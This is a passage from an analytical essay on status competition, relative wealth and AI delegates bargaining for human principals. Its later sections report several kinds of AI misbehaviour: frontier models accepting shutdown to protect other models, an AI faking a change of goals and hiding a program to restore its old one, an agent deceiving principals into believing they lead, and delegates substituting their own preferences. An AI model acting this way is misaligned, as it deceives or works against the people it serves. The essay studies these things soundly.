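People also rank the separate rankings against each other. Cara may be the best player in her village chess club and still know that the national champion would beat all its members at once. Rawls held that political justice should not try to rank associations by value, but this restrains institutions, and people can still privately think one club is better than another.

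Wealth makes such comparisons easy because every group uses money. Even in a society that prized something else, people might still use wealth as a sign of it. Nozick suggested that when people can't observe the quality they value most, they look for a visible substitute, as believers have taken worldly success for a sign of divine grace.

A merged agent would control the pooled resources, so it could make wealth harder to compare by keeping each principal's share private and limiting conspicuous spending. This might help people who dislike being behind, but those who want others to see how rich they are would lose out, and their delegates would ask for compensation.

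### Feeling superior and being superior

*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* lists mastering an obscure hobby and playing the hero of a computer game as possible misfires of the human drive for status, though its author was unsure. Whether they count as misfires depends on what the person wants. The game satisfies people who want only to feel superior, but not those who want to actually stand above others.

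The merged agent could make everyone feel that they are ahead. Ana and Ben can't each be richer than the other, but each can believe they are. But they may know what the agent is doing. Suppose Ana thinks she has an even chance of being ahead, and knows that the agent tells everyone they are ahead. She would hear the same message whether or not it was true, so hearing it should not change her estimate.

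The agent can therefore satisfy everyone honestly only if they keep the feeling when they know the truth, as people who enjoy beating an easy computer opponent do. Otherwise it would have to deceive them. Ana could agree in advance to be deceived and have the agent make her forget that she agreed, but she has no reason to do this if she wants to be richer than Ben, not just to think she is.

Manufactured admiration has the same weakness. *We probably won't just play status games with each other after AGI* asks readers to imagine learning that their closest friend has always been a robot, and expects that most would still care about the friend because the shared memories would still be real. That seems plausible for friendship, but if Ana learned that her admirers would have admired anyone who owned them, she could no longer learn anything about herself from their praise. As one commenter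 points out, training the admirers to seem more independent would not help, because they would be acting that way only to convince her.

Praise from an AI critic would mean more if the critic could really be unimpressed, but such a critic could not honestly call both Ana and Ben the better singer. Several critics with different tastes might each have a different favourite. Several people would then really be the best by some standard, provided nobody had chosen the critics' tastes to produce that result. This would satisfy people who cared more about one critic's opinion than about who had the most admirers.

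## Whether abundance leaves rank as the main thing to want

Advanced AI could make Ana and Ben so rich that they already have all the ordinary goods they want. Some people expect that rank would then be the main thing left for the two to want, because nobody can produce more of it. Their delegates would have less to trade and more to compete for. Economists discussed a version of this prediction long before anyone applied it to AI.

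### From Keynes to Hirsch

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours have, but relative needs only when meeting those needs would make them feel superior to others. He thought relative needs might be insatiable because they rise with the general standard of living. He predicted that people in progressive countries would be four to eight times better off within a century, which might be enough to satisfy their absolute needs.

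Keynes expected that people would then turn to non-economic pursuits rather than devote themselves to outranking each other, with perhaps fifteen hours of work a week to keep them content. He thought wealth would lose its social importance and people would come to see the love of money as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". Some would still chase wealth, but the rest would no longer feel obliged to applaud them. This forecast requires a change in what people admire, and it isn't obvious that growth alone would produce one.

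In 1958 the economist Roy Harrod asked whether the United States was getting close to having enough. His answer, described in *Optimum saving and growth* (Boianovsky, 2015), distinguished democratic wealth, which everyone can have as productivity rises, from oligarchic wealth, which only a minority can ever have. The best part of New York is oligarchic because there is so little of it. Personal services are oligarchic because, however rich a society becomes, its average member can't employ more than one person-year of other people's labour in a year. If one household has ten servants, others must have fewer than the average.

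Much of what the rich enjoy is therefore out of reach for the majority, however fast the economy grows. Harrod inferred that a whole society would run out of things to want at a lower income than its rich minority does. Like Keynes, he thought people would then have to learn to use their leisure, and he recommended spending more on education, especially in the arts.

Hirsch took over Harrod's distinction but reached a gloomier conclusion. As Tyssedal explains, Hirsch thought that once growth had met people's basic needs, they would turn to positional goods they had not aspired to before and compete ever harder for them. They would also argue more about who got what, which had mattered less while growth was making everyone better off.

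Tyssedal stresses that none of this requires anyone to care about status. So even if richer people compete more, they may not care more about rank.

### Which wants fill most slowly

The idea that growth turns spending towards rank relies on the principle that people gain most by spending each pound on whatever they value most at that point. As they get richer, they therefore spend more on whichever want is slowest to be satisfied.

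Suppose Ana spends c on comforts and s on status. One more pound spent on comforts is worth 100/c² to her, and one more pound spent on status is worth 1/s. She does best when these are equal, so c = 10√s.

| Ana's income | Comforts | Status | Share spent on status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 11,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 91% |

Ana always wants more comforts, and she spends a hundred times as much on them in the last row as in the first. She spends most of her money on status only because extra status loses value to her more slowly than extra comforts do.

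The example leaves out Ben. If he also gets richer and spends more on status, each step up the ranking costs Ana more. Brekke and colleagues argue that such price effects can outweigh the shift Hirsch expected, so there is no general reason to think that richer societies seek status more.

Tullock's contest shows how this can happen. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally rich and first place is worth P to each of them. If each spends z on the contest and the rest on comforts, they stop raising z when

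P/(4z) = the value of one more pound of comforts.

If that value halves whenever their spending on comforts doubles, the contest takes the same share of their wealth however rich they become. The share grows only if the value falls faster than this, and it shrinks if the value falls more slowly.

The share spent on the contest can even fall almost to nothing. Suppose each of them values first place at 400, and also values every extra pound given to a favourite cause at 1, however much they have already given. Each then spends £100 on the contest, whether they have £1,000 or £1 million to divide between the two.

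Wanting a larger lead differs from wanting to come first, because no amount of wealth will satisfy it if every extra pound of the lead is worth as much as the last. Ana could then spend everything she has left after buying her comforts on extending her lead, unless she has a stronger want that is equally hard to satisfy.

### Human work and new inventions

Imas expects AI to shift spending towards what he calls the relational sector, where customers value a product partly because a particular person made or provided it. Examples include teaching, care, live performance and handmade clothes. Automation would make other products cheap, leaving people more money to spend on these. If relational work stayed harder to automate, it would also become relatively more expensive and take a growing share of spending, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

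Part of this demand comes from the pleasure of owning what others want but can't have, which Imas and Madarász tested in their exclusion experiments. Imas thinks this kind of comparison could act as a "release valve" for the economy. He had argued earlier that AI might cause demand to collapse, because the owners of capital would already have all they wanted and displaced workers would have no money. But if the owners still want exclusive things made by people, they will keep spending, and some displaced workers will have jobs.

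As evidence, Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who found that rising incomes explain most of the shift of spending and work among farming, manufacturing and services within countries. He also notes that the richest fifth of American households spend significantly more than others on relational services.

In an interview with Imas, Patel wondered whether people serving other people could be a large part of the economy. Harrod's arithmetic suggests that this work could become a large part only through higher prices, since the average person can't buy more than one person-year of it. AI removes that limit for services that customers are happy to get from a machine, but not for those they want from a human.

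Even if spending moves this way, much of it may have little to do with rank. A patient can want a human nurse without caring whether other patients have one too. The money also passes to someone else, whereas the labour and materials that go into a contest are used up.

The economist Philip Trammell raised a broader objection in a comment on the essay. Since the Dark Ages, the rich have probably spent a larger share of their money on human performers than the poor have, and people have become hundreds of times richer. Yet the share spent on human performers is still close to zero. Trammell thinks this is because people keep inventing other things to buy. If so, billionaires' spending today is weak evidence of how everyone will spend their money once AI has invented many more products.

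Imas instead suggests that machine-made goods displaced handmade ones because most households were still short of money and chose whatever was cheap. Once everyone can easily afford machine-made goods, people may start paying for the human element again. That is possible, but Trammell's point applies to rank as well. As long as inventors keep creating new things worth having, people's other wants may never be satisfied enough for rank to become the main thing they want.

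In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill include positional goods among the self-interested wants that may never be satisfied. Their example is a galaxy-scale art installation. They also give a reason to expect more disagreement as people get richer, even if people don't care about rank. People with different values now agree about goods like health and wealth because these help with almost any goal. If two such people each listed the improvements they wanted in order of priority, their lists might start with the same items, but after getting those they would eventually reach items on which they disagreed.

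### Whether people will go on playing status games

*We probably won’t just play status games with each other after AGI* raises two objections to the prediction. One is that AIs will join people's social lives, so humans won't be competing only with each other. The other is that people will change themselves. They may begin with genetic changes or brain implants, then move their minds onto computers, where they could enlarge them or make copies that form "clans". According to the post, it is absurd to suppose that such beings would still be preoccupied with today's social activities.

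One commenter doubts that AIs would take part in human status games. These games have rules, and people admire only those who do something impressive within them. The chess computer Deep Blue doesn't have high status, and neither do athletes who use performance-enhancing drugs. Even if people let AIs compete, everyone would expect them to win, so their victories would impress nobody. If this is right, AIs could be good company for Ana without ending her rivalry with Ben.

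The second objection may be stronger, but more intelligent minds need not be less competitive. Another commenter says that people often want intelligence partly for the status it brings, and compares status competition to a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can into paperclips. Even if 99% of people found better ways to live, status competition could still absorb unlimited wealth, and few other pursuits could. At some point, becoming more intelligent would bring diminishing benefits, and further resources would go into competing for status. People might be able to find better uses for the money together but fail to coordinate on them. The commenter sees something similar in education, housing and healthcare, where greater wealth often leads people to compete for a restricted supply instead of expanding it.

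This shows that people could spend unlimited wealth on status, but not that they would. How much Ana and Ben spend on their contest depends on what else they could do with the money, and the commenter doubts that there is much else. If only 1% of people kept competing, they could still waste a great deal, but everyone else might be able to ignore them, unless the competitors drove up the price of things other people needed or gained enough power to threaten them.

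### A bigger moon or a longer life

Scott Alexander's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (Astral Codex Ten, January 2026) was written for well-off people in Silicon Valley, some of whom feared that anyone who failed to get very rich before AI transformed the economy would be stuck in a "permanent underclass". Alexander thinks it unlikely that a few oligarchs will end up owning everything, and expects that other people would be fine even if they did. He jokes that because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. He says it would be a waste to spend these years trying to get a moon 20% bigger than everyone else's.

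Alexander suggests doing something worth remembering instead. If humanity spreads across galaxies, a vast number of historians will study the few people alive now. Nobody remembers who was the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem the year Jesus died, but churches are named after St Veronica, who gave him a cloth to wipe his face.

This advice would replace one status goal with another that is easier to share. With enough historians, millions of people could each have real admirers, unlike the artificial ones an AI might supply, but they still couldn't all be the most admired.

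Critics of *AI 2040* treat inequality as a much more serious problem. In this scenario, which AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation and not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Everyone in its epilogue is rich by the standards of 2026, but people's wealth from before advanced AI shapes who permanently owns the resources of space, and some people buy up other people's galaxies.

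In July 2026 one critic objected that these differences in wealth would affect how long people lived. Minds need energy to keep running, and a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one. Someone with a single galaxy would therefore live roughly a thousandth as long as someone with a thousand.

Alexander assumes that, beyond a certain point, extra wealth brings little except higher rank. The critic assumes that each additional galaxy adds about as many years of life as the last. If Ana wants more galaxies for the extra years, she doesn't have a status goal. She and Ben may still compete fiercely because they can reach only so many galaxies, but their delegates can divide the galaxies and give both principals very long lives.

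Another participant in the discussion worried about power, because rich people can pay to get laws passed in their favour and then use those laws to take still more from everyone else. A merged agent that reliably protected everyone's share might remove this worry.

The critic proposed giving everyone a share of space that they can't sell, lease or use as collateral. After the Soviet Union broke up, ordinary Russians received shares in state companies, but many sold them cheaply and a few people soon gained control of the companies. A ban on transfers would stop Ana from buying Ben's galaxies to get ahead of him. It could also stop their delegates from pooling those galaxies in a merged agent, unless the ban exempted mergers.

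Fear of a permanent ranking can also increase the losses from a status contest before any merger. People who expect to keep whatever they hold when advanced AI arrives have a reason to take reckless bets now and to oppose safety measures that might delay their gains. An early agreement between delegates would avoid more of these losses than a late one, because the principals may already have spent the money or taken the risks by the time of a late agreement.

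All of this assumes that today's property rights survive. If they don't, the delegates may have nothing to pool. *Dos Capital* quotes several people who doubt they will survive, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who sees no reason for a superintelligent AI to care what human law says about ownership. One reply to *On Owning Galaxies* accepts that their survival is uncertain but argues that the scenario is worth considering, since companies may build AI that follows the companies' own specifications rather than AI that redistributes all wealth for the common good.

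### Moving wealth into goods that everyone values

However rich people become, they might keep spending on moral goals as well as status. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* discusses outcomes that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Once such an outcome is achieved, everyone who wanted it benefits, including those who paid nothing.

Its main example has a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. A galaxy of simulations is worth 1,000 to its owner, and a galaxy of the shared good is worth 1 to every person. People acting alone would each choose simulations and get 1,000. If they all chose the shared good, each would get 1,000,000. More generally, everyone gains from choosing the shared good together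 if the number of people is larger than the factor by which each prefers the private good.

Forethought used to worry that people would put consumption or status competitions ahead of their shared moral goals. The example suggests that this might not matter much, because if enough people care even slightly about a shared goal, they could all do better by agreeing to spend everything on it.

Status spending should be easier to give up than simulations, because rivals who all cut back in proportion can keep the same chances of winning. If Ana and Ben each cut their spending on a contest from £100 to £1, together they save £198. They may prefer to keep it, because Ben would add only one pound for each pound Ana gives to a cause. In a group of a million, each pound a member gives could bring in 999,999 more from the others, so they could all gain by giving their savings to a cause that each of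 them values only slightly.

But each person would rather let the others provide the shared good. If everyone else chooses it, a person who keeps their own galaxy gets 999,999 from the others and 1,000 from their simulations, for a total of 1,000,999. That is 999 more than they would get by joining in.

A contract that takes effect only when enough people sign can help, but perhaps not by much. The smallest group that can gain has 1,001 members, who each get 1,001 instead of 1,000. They all have a reason to stay if the contract lapses when anyone leaves, but the other 998,999 people keep their galaxies and get 2,001 each. A contract that required everyone to sign would do far more good, but a single person who didn't value the shared good could block it or demand a large payment.

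Forethought expects this problem to be surprisingly hard to solve, even with superintelligent help. People might even alter their own values so that they no longer cared about the shared good and had no reason to contribute to it. Social pressure can get people to contribute, but it probably works best in communities of hundreds or thousands. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely while letting governments tax people to fund the shared goods they vote for.

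A merged agent could also prevent free-riding among its members, because it controls their resources. But it can't stop people from refusing to join, and status goals make refusal more tempting if the members are giving their galaxies away, because anyone who stays outside rises in the wealth ranking without doing anything. When a merger makes its members richer instead, people who care about relative wealth don't want to be left out.

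This changes if people admire each other for what they give. Anyone who refused to contribute would then rank last, and rivalry would raise money for the cause. Ana and Ben could each give the £100 they would have spent on their contest and still have the same even chance of coming first. Admiring people for giving wouldn't help if Ana specifically wants to be richer than Ben, because each gift reduces her wealth.

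The delegates might also avoid free-riding if they make decisions in the same way. Forethought discusses agents who treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents will choose, even in civilisations they can never contact. If Ana's delegate thinks staying out would mean all the others stay out too, it is choosing between 1,000 and 1,000,000, so it joins. This depends on how closely the delegates' decisions match and whether they accept this reasoning.

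Strong relative goals can prevent a deal even when nobody can free-ride. Suppose Ana has £200, Ben has £100, and Ana cares about the size of her lead. If both give half their wealth to a cause, the lead shrinks from £100 to £50. If each gives £50, the lead stays at £100, but Ben gives half his wealth and Ana only a quarter of hers.

Ana might also mind how much satisfaction Ben gets from the cause. If the result is worth 1 to her and 4 to him, and her relative weight is 0.5, she ends up worse off by 1 and would need compensation to agree. But someone who wants factory farming to end probably won't mind that Ben is pleased about it too.

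Forethought's argument for redirecting everything also assumes that people value each extra unit of the shared good as much as the last. People today often act as if they spend a fixed share of their money on each kind of good, whatever it costs. Someone who spends this way wouldn't give more just because a million others matched the gift. A truce over status would still raise some money for the cause. If Ana gives away a tenth of whatever she doesn't spend on the contest, the £99 she saves adds £9.90 to her gifts.

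## Whether AI delegates should act on status goals, and whether they do

If status goals make a merger harder, the simplest solution may be to leave them out of the joint utility function. Ana and Ben would then have to accept whatever status ranking resulted. Several economists and philosophers have argued for ignoring some preferences when adding up what is good for a society, though their arguments were about morality, not bargaining.

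### Which wants should count

Harsanyi's theorem applies to any preferences people have, but he thought a moral sum should leave some of them out. In an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he first replaced people's actual preferences with the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. He then excluded any remaining preferences that were clearly antisocial, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In his view, our duties to other people rest on general goodwill, and goodwill towards Ana cannot oblige anyone to help her hurt Ben out of malice. He still counted Ana as a member of the moral community, but not the hostile part of her personality. Harsanyi noted that the philosopher Leonard Nelson had similarly distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests without giving a clear test, and he left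 that problem for another occasion.

The philosopher R. M. Hare defended counting every desire, including cruel ones. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, describes the dispute and an example from the economist Amartya Sen. In one society, the government takes money from a rich person and gives it to a poor one. In another, it lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. If each person's utility is the same in both societies, a theory that looks only at amounts of utility cannot prefer the first. Hare replied that such cases are too far-fetched to test a moral theory, because hardly anyone's cruel desires are strong enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. But Chang points out that the desires don't have to be strong if enough people share them.

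This reply matters for status goals, which may be weak in many people but still very common. If a million people would each pay a tenth of a penny to see Cara fall a little further behind them, together they would pay £1,000. A merged agent that counted all their wishes equally could impose a loss of almost £1,000 on her.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a different line, between personal preferences, about what someone gets, and external preferences, about what other people get. *The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy* explains that he wanted to ignore external preferences to avoid double counting. Ana's and Ben's wishes to be rich both count, but Ana's wish that Ben be poor does not. Double counting is easiest to see with a friendly wish. Suppose Ana and Ben both want the same £100, and Cara wants Ben to have it because she admires him. Counting all three preferences favours Ben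 by two to one, although only he and Ana want the money for themselves.

It is less clear that a status goal gives its owner an extra vote. If the delegates scale each person's utility from 0 for that person's worst outcome to 1 for their best, Ana's wish to lead takes up part of her scale and leaves less room for her other wants. She gains some influence over who leads but loses some over everything else.

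Critics also doubt that anyone can draw a clear line between the two kinds of preference, as the dictionary mentions. A wish for a larger lead shows how much can depend on where the line goes. Suppose Ana and Ben have £100 to divide and each values money at its square root. Ana also cares about her lead, so her utility is √x₁ + (√x₁ − √x₂), while Ben's is just √x₂. With equal weights, the merged agent could treat her status goal in three ways:

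| What the agent counts | Sum it maximises | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2√x₁ | £100 | £0 |
| Everything except Ana's wish that Ben have less | 2√x₁ + √x₂ | £80 | £20 |
| Nothing that concerns her lead | √x₁ + √x₂ | £50 | £50 |

The middle row shows the most literal way to ignore an external preference, but Ana still benefits from having a status goal. To avoid this, the agent has to drop her whole wish for a lead, including the part about her own money.

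Robert Goodin calls this kind of filtering "laundering preferences". Chang cites his point that information about why people want something is still information about their utility. If so, an agent can consider the motives behind a want without appealing to anything beyond what people want, which weakens Sen's complaint. But the agent still needs a way to decide which motives to reject, and once motives matter, Ana's delegate has a reason to describe Ana's as favorably as possible.

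### Excelling and wanting others to do badly

Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* lists social status among the ordinary things people want, alongside money, success, love and respect. He therefore seems to have thought that wanting status was acceptable and that envy was not. Most people would probably agree. Ana could become a better pianist than Ben if she practised for years or if he broke a finger, but only hoping for his injury would be hostile.

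The difference is harder to see in what people do. *Antisocial Preferences*, an essay on the website Edge, describes such preferences as a willingness to make others worse off even at some sacrifice to oneself. By this test, almost any wish for a larger lead is antisocial if harming the other person takes a small enough sacrifice. With a relative weight of 0.4, Ana would pay up to 40p to make Ben lose £1, even if she bore him no ill will and would much rather get ahead by earning more.

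A test based on motives has a different problem. Harsanyi's list includes envy but not the pleasure of being ahead. Suppose Ben is richer than Ana, and each extra pound of the gap lowers her utility by 0.5 through envy and raises his by 0.5 through pride. If the agent gives both equal weight, they cancel out. If it counts only his pride, each extra pound adds 0.5 to joint utility, so the agent has a reason to keep her poor. A rule that excludes envy should therefore also exclude pride in being ahead.

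It may be better to restrict how the agent can serve a status goal. For example, it could be allowed to pay for Ana's piano lessons but not to interfere with Ben's practice. This works well for skills, since her lessons don't make him play worse. It works less well for wealth, because any money the agent gives Ana from the common pool is no longer available to Ben.

### Consent or compulsion

Even if a merger should exclude status goals, people who hold them may refuse to join. A delegate compares the merger with what its principal would get without it, counting everything the principal wants, including wants that a moral theory would ignore.

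Suppose first place is worth 10 to Ana, and without a merger she would have an 80% chance of beating Ben to it. The contest would leave her with other goods worth 20, for an expected total of 28. A merged agent that ignores rank would give her other goods worth 22 and a 50% chance of first place, for an expected total of 27, so her delegate should refuse the merger.

She would join if the merger gave her other goods worth more than 23. The merged agent has no reason to compensate her for a goal it ignores, so the delegates would have to set the weights or agree on the compensation in advance. Her status goal would then affect how much she got, even though the joint utility function didn't include it. She would also gain by exaggerating how much she wanted status, as people who sell their rank do.

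Excluding status goals is easiest when nobody expects to win a higher rank, because most objections will come from people who expect to win one. If Ana and Ben care equally about rank and have equal chances, neither loses anything by ignoring it, and both save the resources they would have used to compete.

Ignoring rank can also block deals that everyone wants. If Ana offers to pay Ben to swap ranks with her, an agent that ignores rank counts only the goods that would change hands, so it has no reason to arrange the swap.

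To avoid conflicts like this, Chang proposes that whatever everyone prefers should take priority, and that principles of fairness should apply only when people's preferences conflict. Anyone a principle protects can therefore waive that protection. The merged agent would allow Ana and Ben to swap places, but it would not move Ben down against his will because Ana would enjoy first place more. This rule seems sensible for most people, though it would also let two very envious principals agree to destroy their wealth.

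If people don't agree to exclude status goals, they have to be forced to. A government could require every merged agent to ignore rank, but this would not be enough if Ana could stay outside the merger and still beat Ben in an open contest, because her fallback would still be worth 28. The government would have to restrict the contest too, and a government with the power to do that could also suppress other unpopular wants. Rules that companies set for their own delegates have a similar weakness, because if one company's delegates refuse to pursue status goals, Ana can hire a delegate from another.

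### Agreeing to care less

The delegates could agree to weaken status goals instead of ignoring them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) discusses when an AI would change its own utility function. An AI usually has good reason not to, because it judges any new goal by its present one. An AI that wants only paperclips will normally expect to get the most paperclips by keeping that goal. But if other agents can see at least part of its goals, they may treat it better after a change. For example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser might each adopt a goal that weights both items equally, because each expects the alliance to produce more of the item it originally wanted.

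The same test makes it hard to help people with very strong status goals. Suppose Ana and Ben have relative weights of 1.2 and could save £2 each by merging. Each would gain 2 from their own saving and lose 2.4 from the other's, so neither wants the deal. If both cut their weights to 0.5, the deal would be worth 1 to each by their new goals. By their present goals, it would still make each worse off by 0.4, so they have no reason to cut their weights.

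Weakening status goals can pass the test when the weights are lower and there are more people. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each have a weight of 0.8, a merger of two saves £1 per member, and a merger of all three saves £2 per member. In the full merger, each gains 0.4. But a pair can gain 0.6 each by leaving out the third person, who loses 0.8, so the full merger is likely to break up. If a pair forms and chance decides who is left out, each person can expect to gain only about 0.13. With weights of 0.5, the full merger would be worth 1 to each member and a pair only 0.75, so nobody would want to break away. Judged by their original weights, each would then gain 0.4 instead of an expected 0.13.

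Miller and colleagues expect each AI to gain even more from convincingly faking a change of goal than from really changing, since a real change sometimes makes it act against its old goal. It might also hide a program that restores the old goal later. Other agents will look for such programs, and so will the changed AI, because it now wants to keep its new goal. This checking makes the change less worthwhile.

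Delegates can let others inspect their code, but Ana can't prove what she wants, so it may be easier to change her delegate's goal and leave hers unchanged. Her delegate could act as if her weight were 0.5 while her actual weight stayed at 0.8. She would be better off by her own standards if this kept the full merger together. This works only if she can't replace the delegate as soon as Ben offers her a place in a pair.

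A series of changes can go wrong even if each one is voluntary. In an example from Miller and colleagues, the allied paperclip and thumbtack AIs meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The AI that originally wanted only paperclips now wants none. It could have prevented this by accepting the first change only on the condition that every later one also serve its original goal. Ana's delegate would need a similar safeguard, or several small concessions about rank might leave it serving somebody else.

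Delegates that can alter their goals may also make those goals more competitive. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 can probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents would get nothing because they can't both have $80. An agreement to weaken status goals should therefore also forbid delegates from strengthening them to bargain better.

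### Would people want to change themselves?

Advanced AI might eventually offer people a safe way to care less about rank. According to Sen and Williams, the economist James Mirrlees suggested ignoring some of the unhappiness people feel about others' choices when they could decide not to feel it. Most people can't do this, but some would probably like to.

Harsanyi discussed the similar case of a drug addict who decides after careful thought that life would be better without the drug but can't resist taking it. He took the considered judgement as the addict's real preference, at least if the addict showed they were serious, for example by seeking medical help. Someone who is miserable because a brother earns more may likewise decide that life would be better without envy but be unable to stop feeling it. Harsanyi also discounted preferences that people talk themselves into because they seem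 fashionable or sophisticated, and some status goals may be of this kind.

People who think carefully about a desire may also decide to keep it. Harsanyi expected most dying patients who depended on painkillers to want to go on taking them, while Freud refused strong ones so that he could think clearly. An ambitious scientist might decide that the wish to outdo rivals was worth its frustrations because it led to good work. People may also feel that without their ambition they would be somebody else.

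More people would probably give up the pain of being behind than the pleasure of being ahead, and they would want others to change at the same time. If Ana cuts her weight from 0.5 to 0 on her own, the smallest share of the savings she will accept falls from a third to almost nothing. Ben's delegate may then offer her little more than that, which would leave her with less to spend, even though she would no longer mind Ben being richer.

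### What today's models do with money

None of this matters much if AI delegates don't do what their principals want. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) distinguish problems of control, in which an agent fails to act as its principal wants, from problems of cooperation, in which agents work badly together. They show that agents can be perfectly faithful and individually capable and still produce very poor results for their principals. They also compare the best achievable average result with the average if everyone could have their favourite outcome at once. If Ana and Ben care only about first place and each values it at 1, the best achievable average is 0.5, since only one of them can come first, while the average if both could have it is 1. Better delegates can't close that gap, but they can avoid further losses.

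A delegate with tastes of its own may add such losses. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight language models play the dictator game, in which the model decides what share of a sum of money to offer another player. If the other player refuses, the model keeps everything, so a selfish model should offer nothing. Most of the models offered close to half, but Gemma 3 offered nothing and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little.

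The researchers also estimated how much the models disliked unequal outcomes. In their formula, a player does best by offering half if the weight on disliking being ahead is above 0.5. That weight was between about 1.5 and 3.7 for all but one of the nine models with estimates, while a review of human experiments puts people's aversion to inequality at roughly 0.4 to 0.5. Disliking being ahead is the opposite of a status goal, so a delegate with this dislike would be a poor choice for a principal who wants to lead.

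But Llama 4 and other models became more selfish as the task grew more abstract. Llama 4's offers fell to zero when Cook and colleagues presented the same choice as a currency trader's decision about how large a discount to offer. Some of the apparent fairness may also have come from confusing the dictator game with the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Phi 4, for example, justified an offer of 40% by saying that people commonly accept offers of about that size. That is a good reason in the ultimatum game but not in the dictator game, where the model loses nothing if the other player refuses.

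The models' behaviour also depended on whom they were acting for. Mistral Small 3.1 advised a player to offer about 1% of the money, but offered about 44% when it played that role itself. Llama 4 Scout did much the same. These models might therefore serve a competitive user better than their own choices suggest. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 recommended giving away slightly more than half even as advisers, although nobody had told them the player wanted to be generous.

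Cook and colleagues then asked the models to act like 60 fictional people with different jobs, ages and backgrounds. For Gemma 3, the choice of person explained about two thirds of the variation in offers, but for every other model it explained less than 6%. This is a weak test of how faithfully the models represent people, because the descriptions didn't say how much each person cared about money or rank. Still, the result suggests that a delegate may need explicit instructions, since it may not infer from a user's background what deal the user would want.

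### Catching status goals from other agents

AI agents can also start to pursue status without being asked to. In *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 3 to simulate 50 residents of Los Angeles. Over five days, the agents bought food, clothes, gadgets and accessories in a market. In one version, they also went on a first date each day, where they learned about something their partner was wearing and then talked for 80 turns.

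Luxury and collectible items made up about 35% of purchases with the dates and 21% without them. Their share of bids rose from about 12% to 31%. The prices of Chanel handbags and Labubu dolls climbed after the agents began to meet. The effect was similar with invented brands, so the model's existing knowledge of famous brands can't fully explain the result. High prices can't fully explain it either, since the agents bought even more status goods when the researchers fixed the initial prices.

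The agents may have been imitating each other, which is how Cross and colleagues explain the results, without wanting to outrank anyone. The researchers also told the agents to ask what a person like them would do, which invites an agent on a date to try to make a good impression. Still, the result should worry anyone who sends a delegate to talk to other delegates. If Ana doesn't care about handbags, she won't want her delegate to start bidding for them because Ben's delegate mentioned one.

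### Generosity between frontier models

More capable models can be very generous to each other. Perrault and Wilder tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (October 2026), using a simulated world where models earned credits by completing tasks. Every round cost 10 credits, and a model whose balance fell below zero would be shut down. The models chose between packages that gave different amounts to themselves and to another model.

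Claude Fable 5.1 valued other models' credits as much as its own in nearly all cases, and would let itself be shut down to keep another model running. It was less willing to protect a model that spent its spare credits on video games. GPT-5.6 Sol valued the other model's credits equally only if the description called that model its "continuation" or "fork", or said it had similar goals. It often accepted shutdown to give a "continuation" 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a "fork", although the two descriptions were otherwise identical.

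In the notation for relative wealth, valuing another's credits as much as one's own means a relative weight of −1. A delegate with this attitude in a negotiation would not care how Ana and Ben divided their savings, so Ben's delegate could take nearly everything. However, the models in this experiment were choosing for themselves, not for a user, and they responded strongly to the setting. When Perrault and Wilder said that they would judge the models by the average credits each one earned, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became much less generous. When they said that future partners would see each model's choices, both gave more to models unlike themselves.

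In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol usually refused to let another model be shut down in return for 100 credits, but it often accepted when the other model had different weights and similar capabilities. It may have treated that model as a competitor. The experiment can't confirm this, because the models never had the chance to pay to make another model worse off when they had nothing else to gain.

### Serving a user who wants to lead

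Developers can train a model to follow a particular utility function. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* that GPT-4o cooperated too much in standard economic games and responded too little to the payoffs. They trained one version to maximise its own payoff and another to weigh its own payoff against what would be right if everyone did the same. Training on a small set of artificial examples made the two versions behave differently, and the differences carried over to new tasks. When each version acted as one of two competing sellers and the prompt stressed competition, the self-interested version charged the price that standard theory predicts and the moral version charged less.

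This suggests that a developer could also train a delegate to follow a user's status goal, though neither of these versions had one. A tester could check whether a delegate serves its user by giving it the same negotiation for users with different relative weights. It should refuse any offer below a third of the savings for a user with a weight of 0.5, and any offer below three quarters for a user with a weight of 3. A delegate that accepts half for both is following its own standard of fairness, and one that demands three quarters for both is too competitive for the first user. The test should also vary the wording, since a delegate that is faithful only when the task looks like a currency trade is not much use.

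### Better delegates as positional goods

Weak bargaining can cost users money. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that language-model agents overpay in negotiations. If a stronger delegate gets better terms from a weaker one, people will have a reason to compete to have the better delegate, even if none of them cares about rank.

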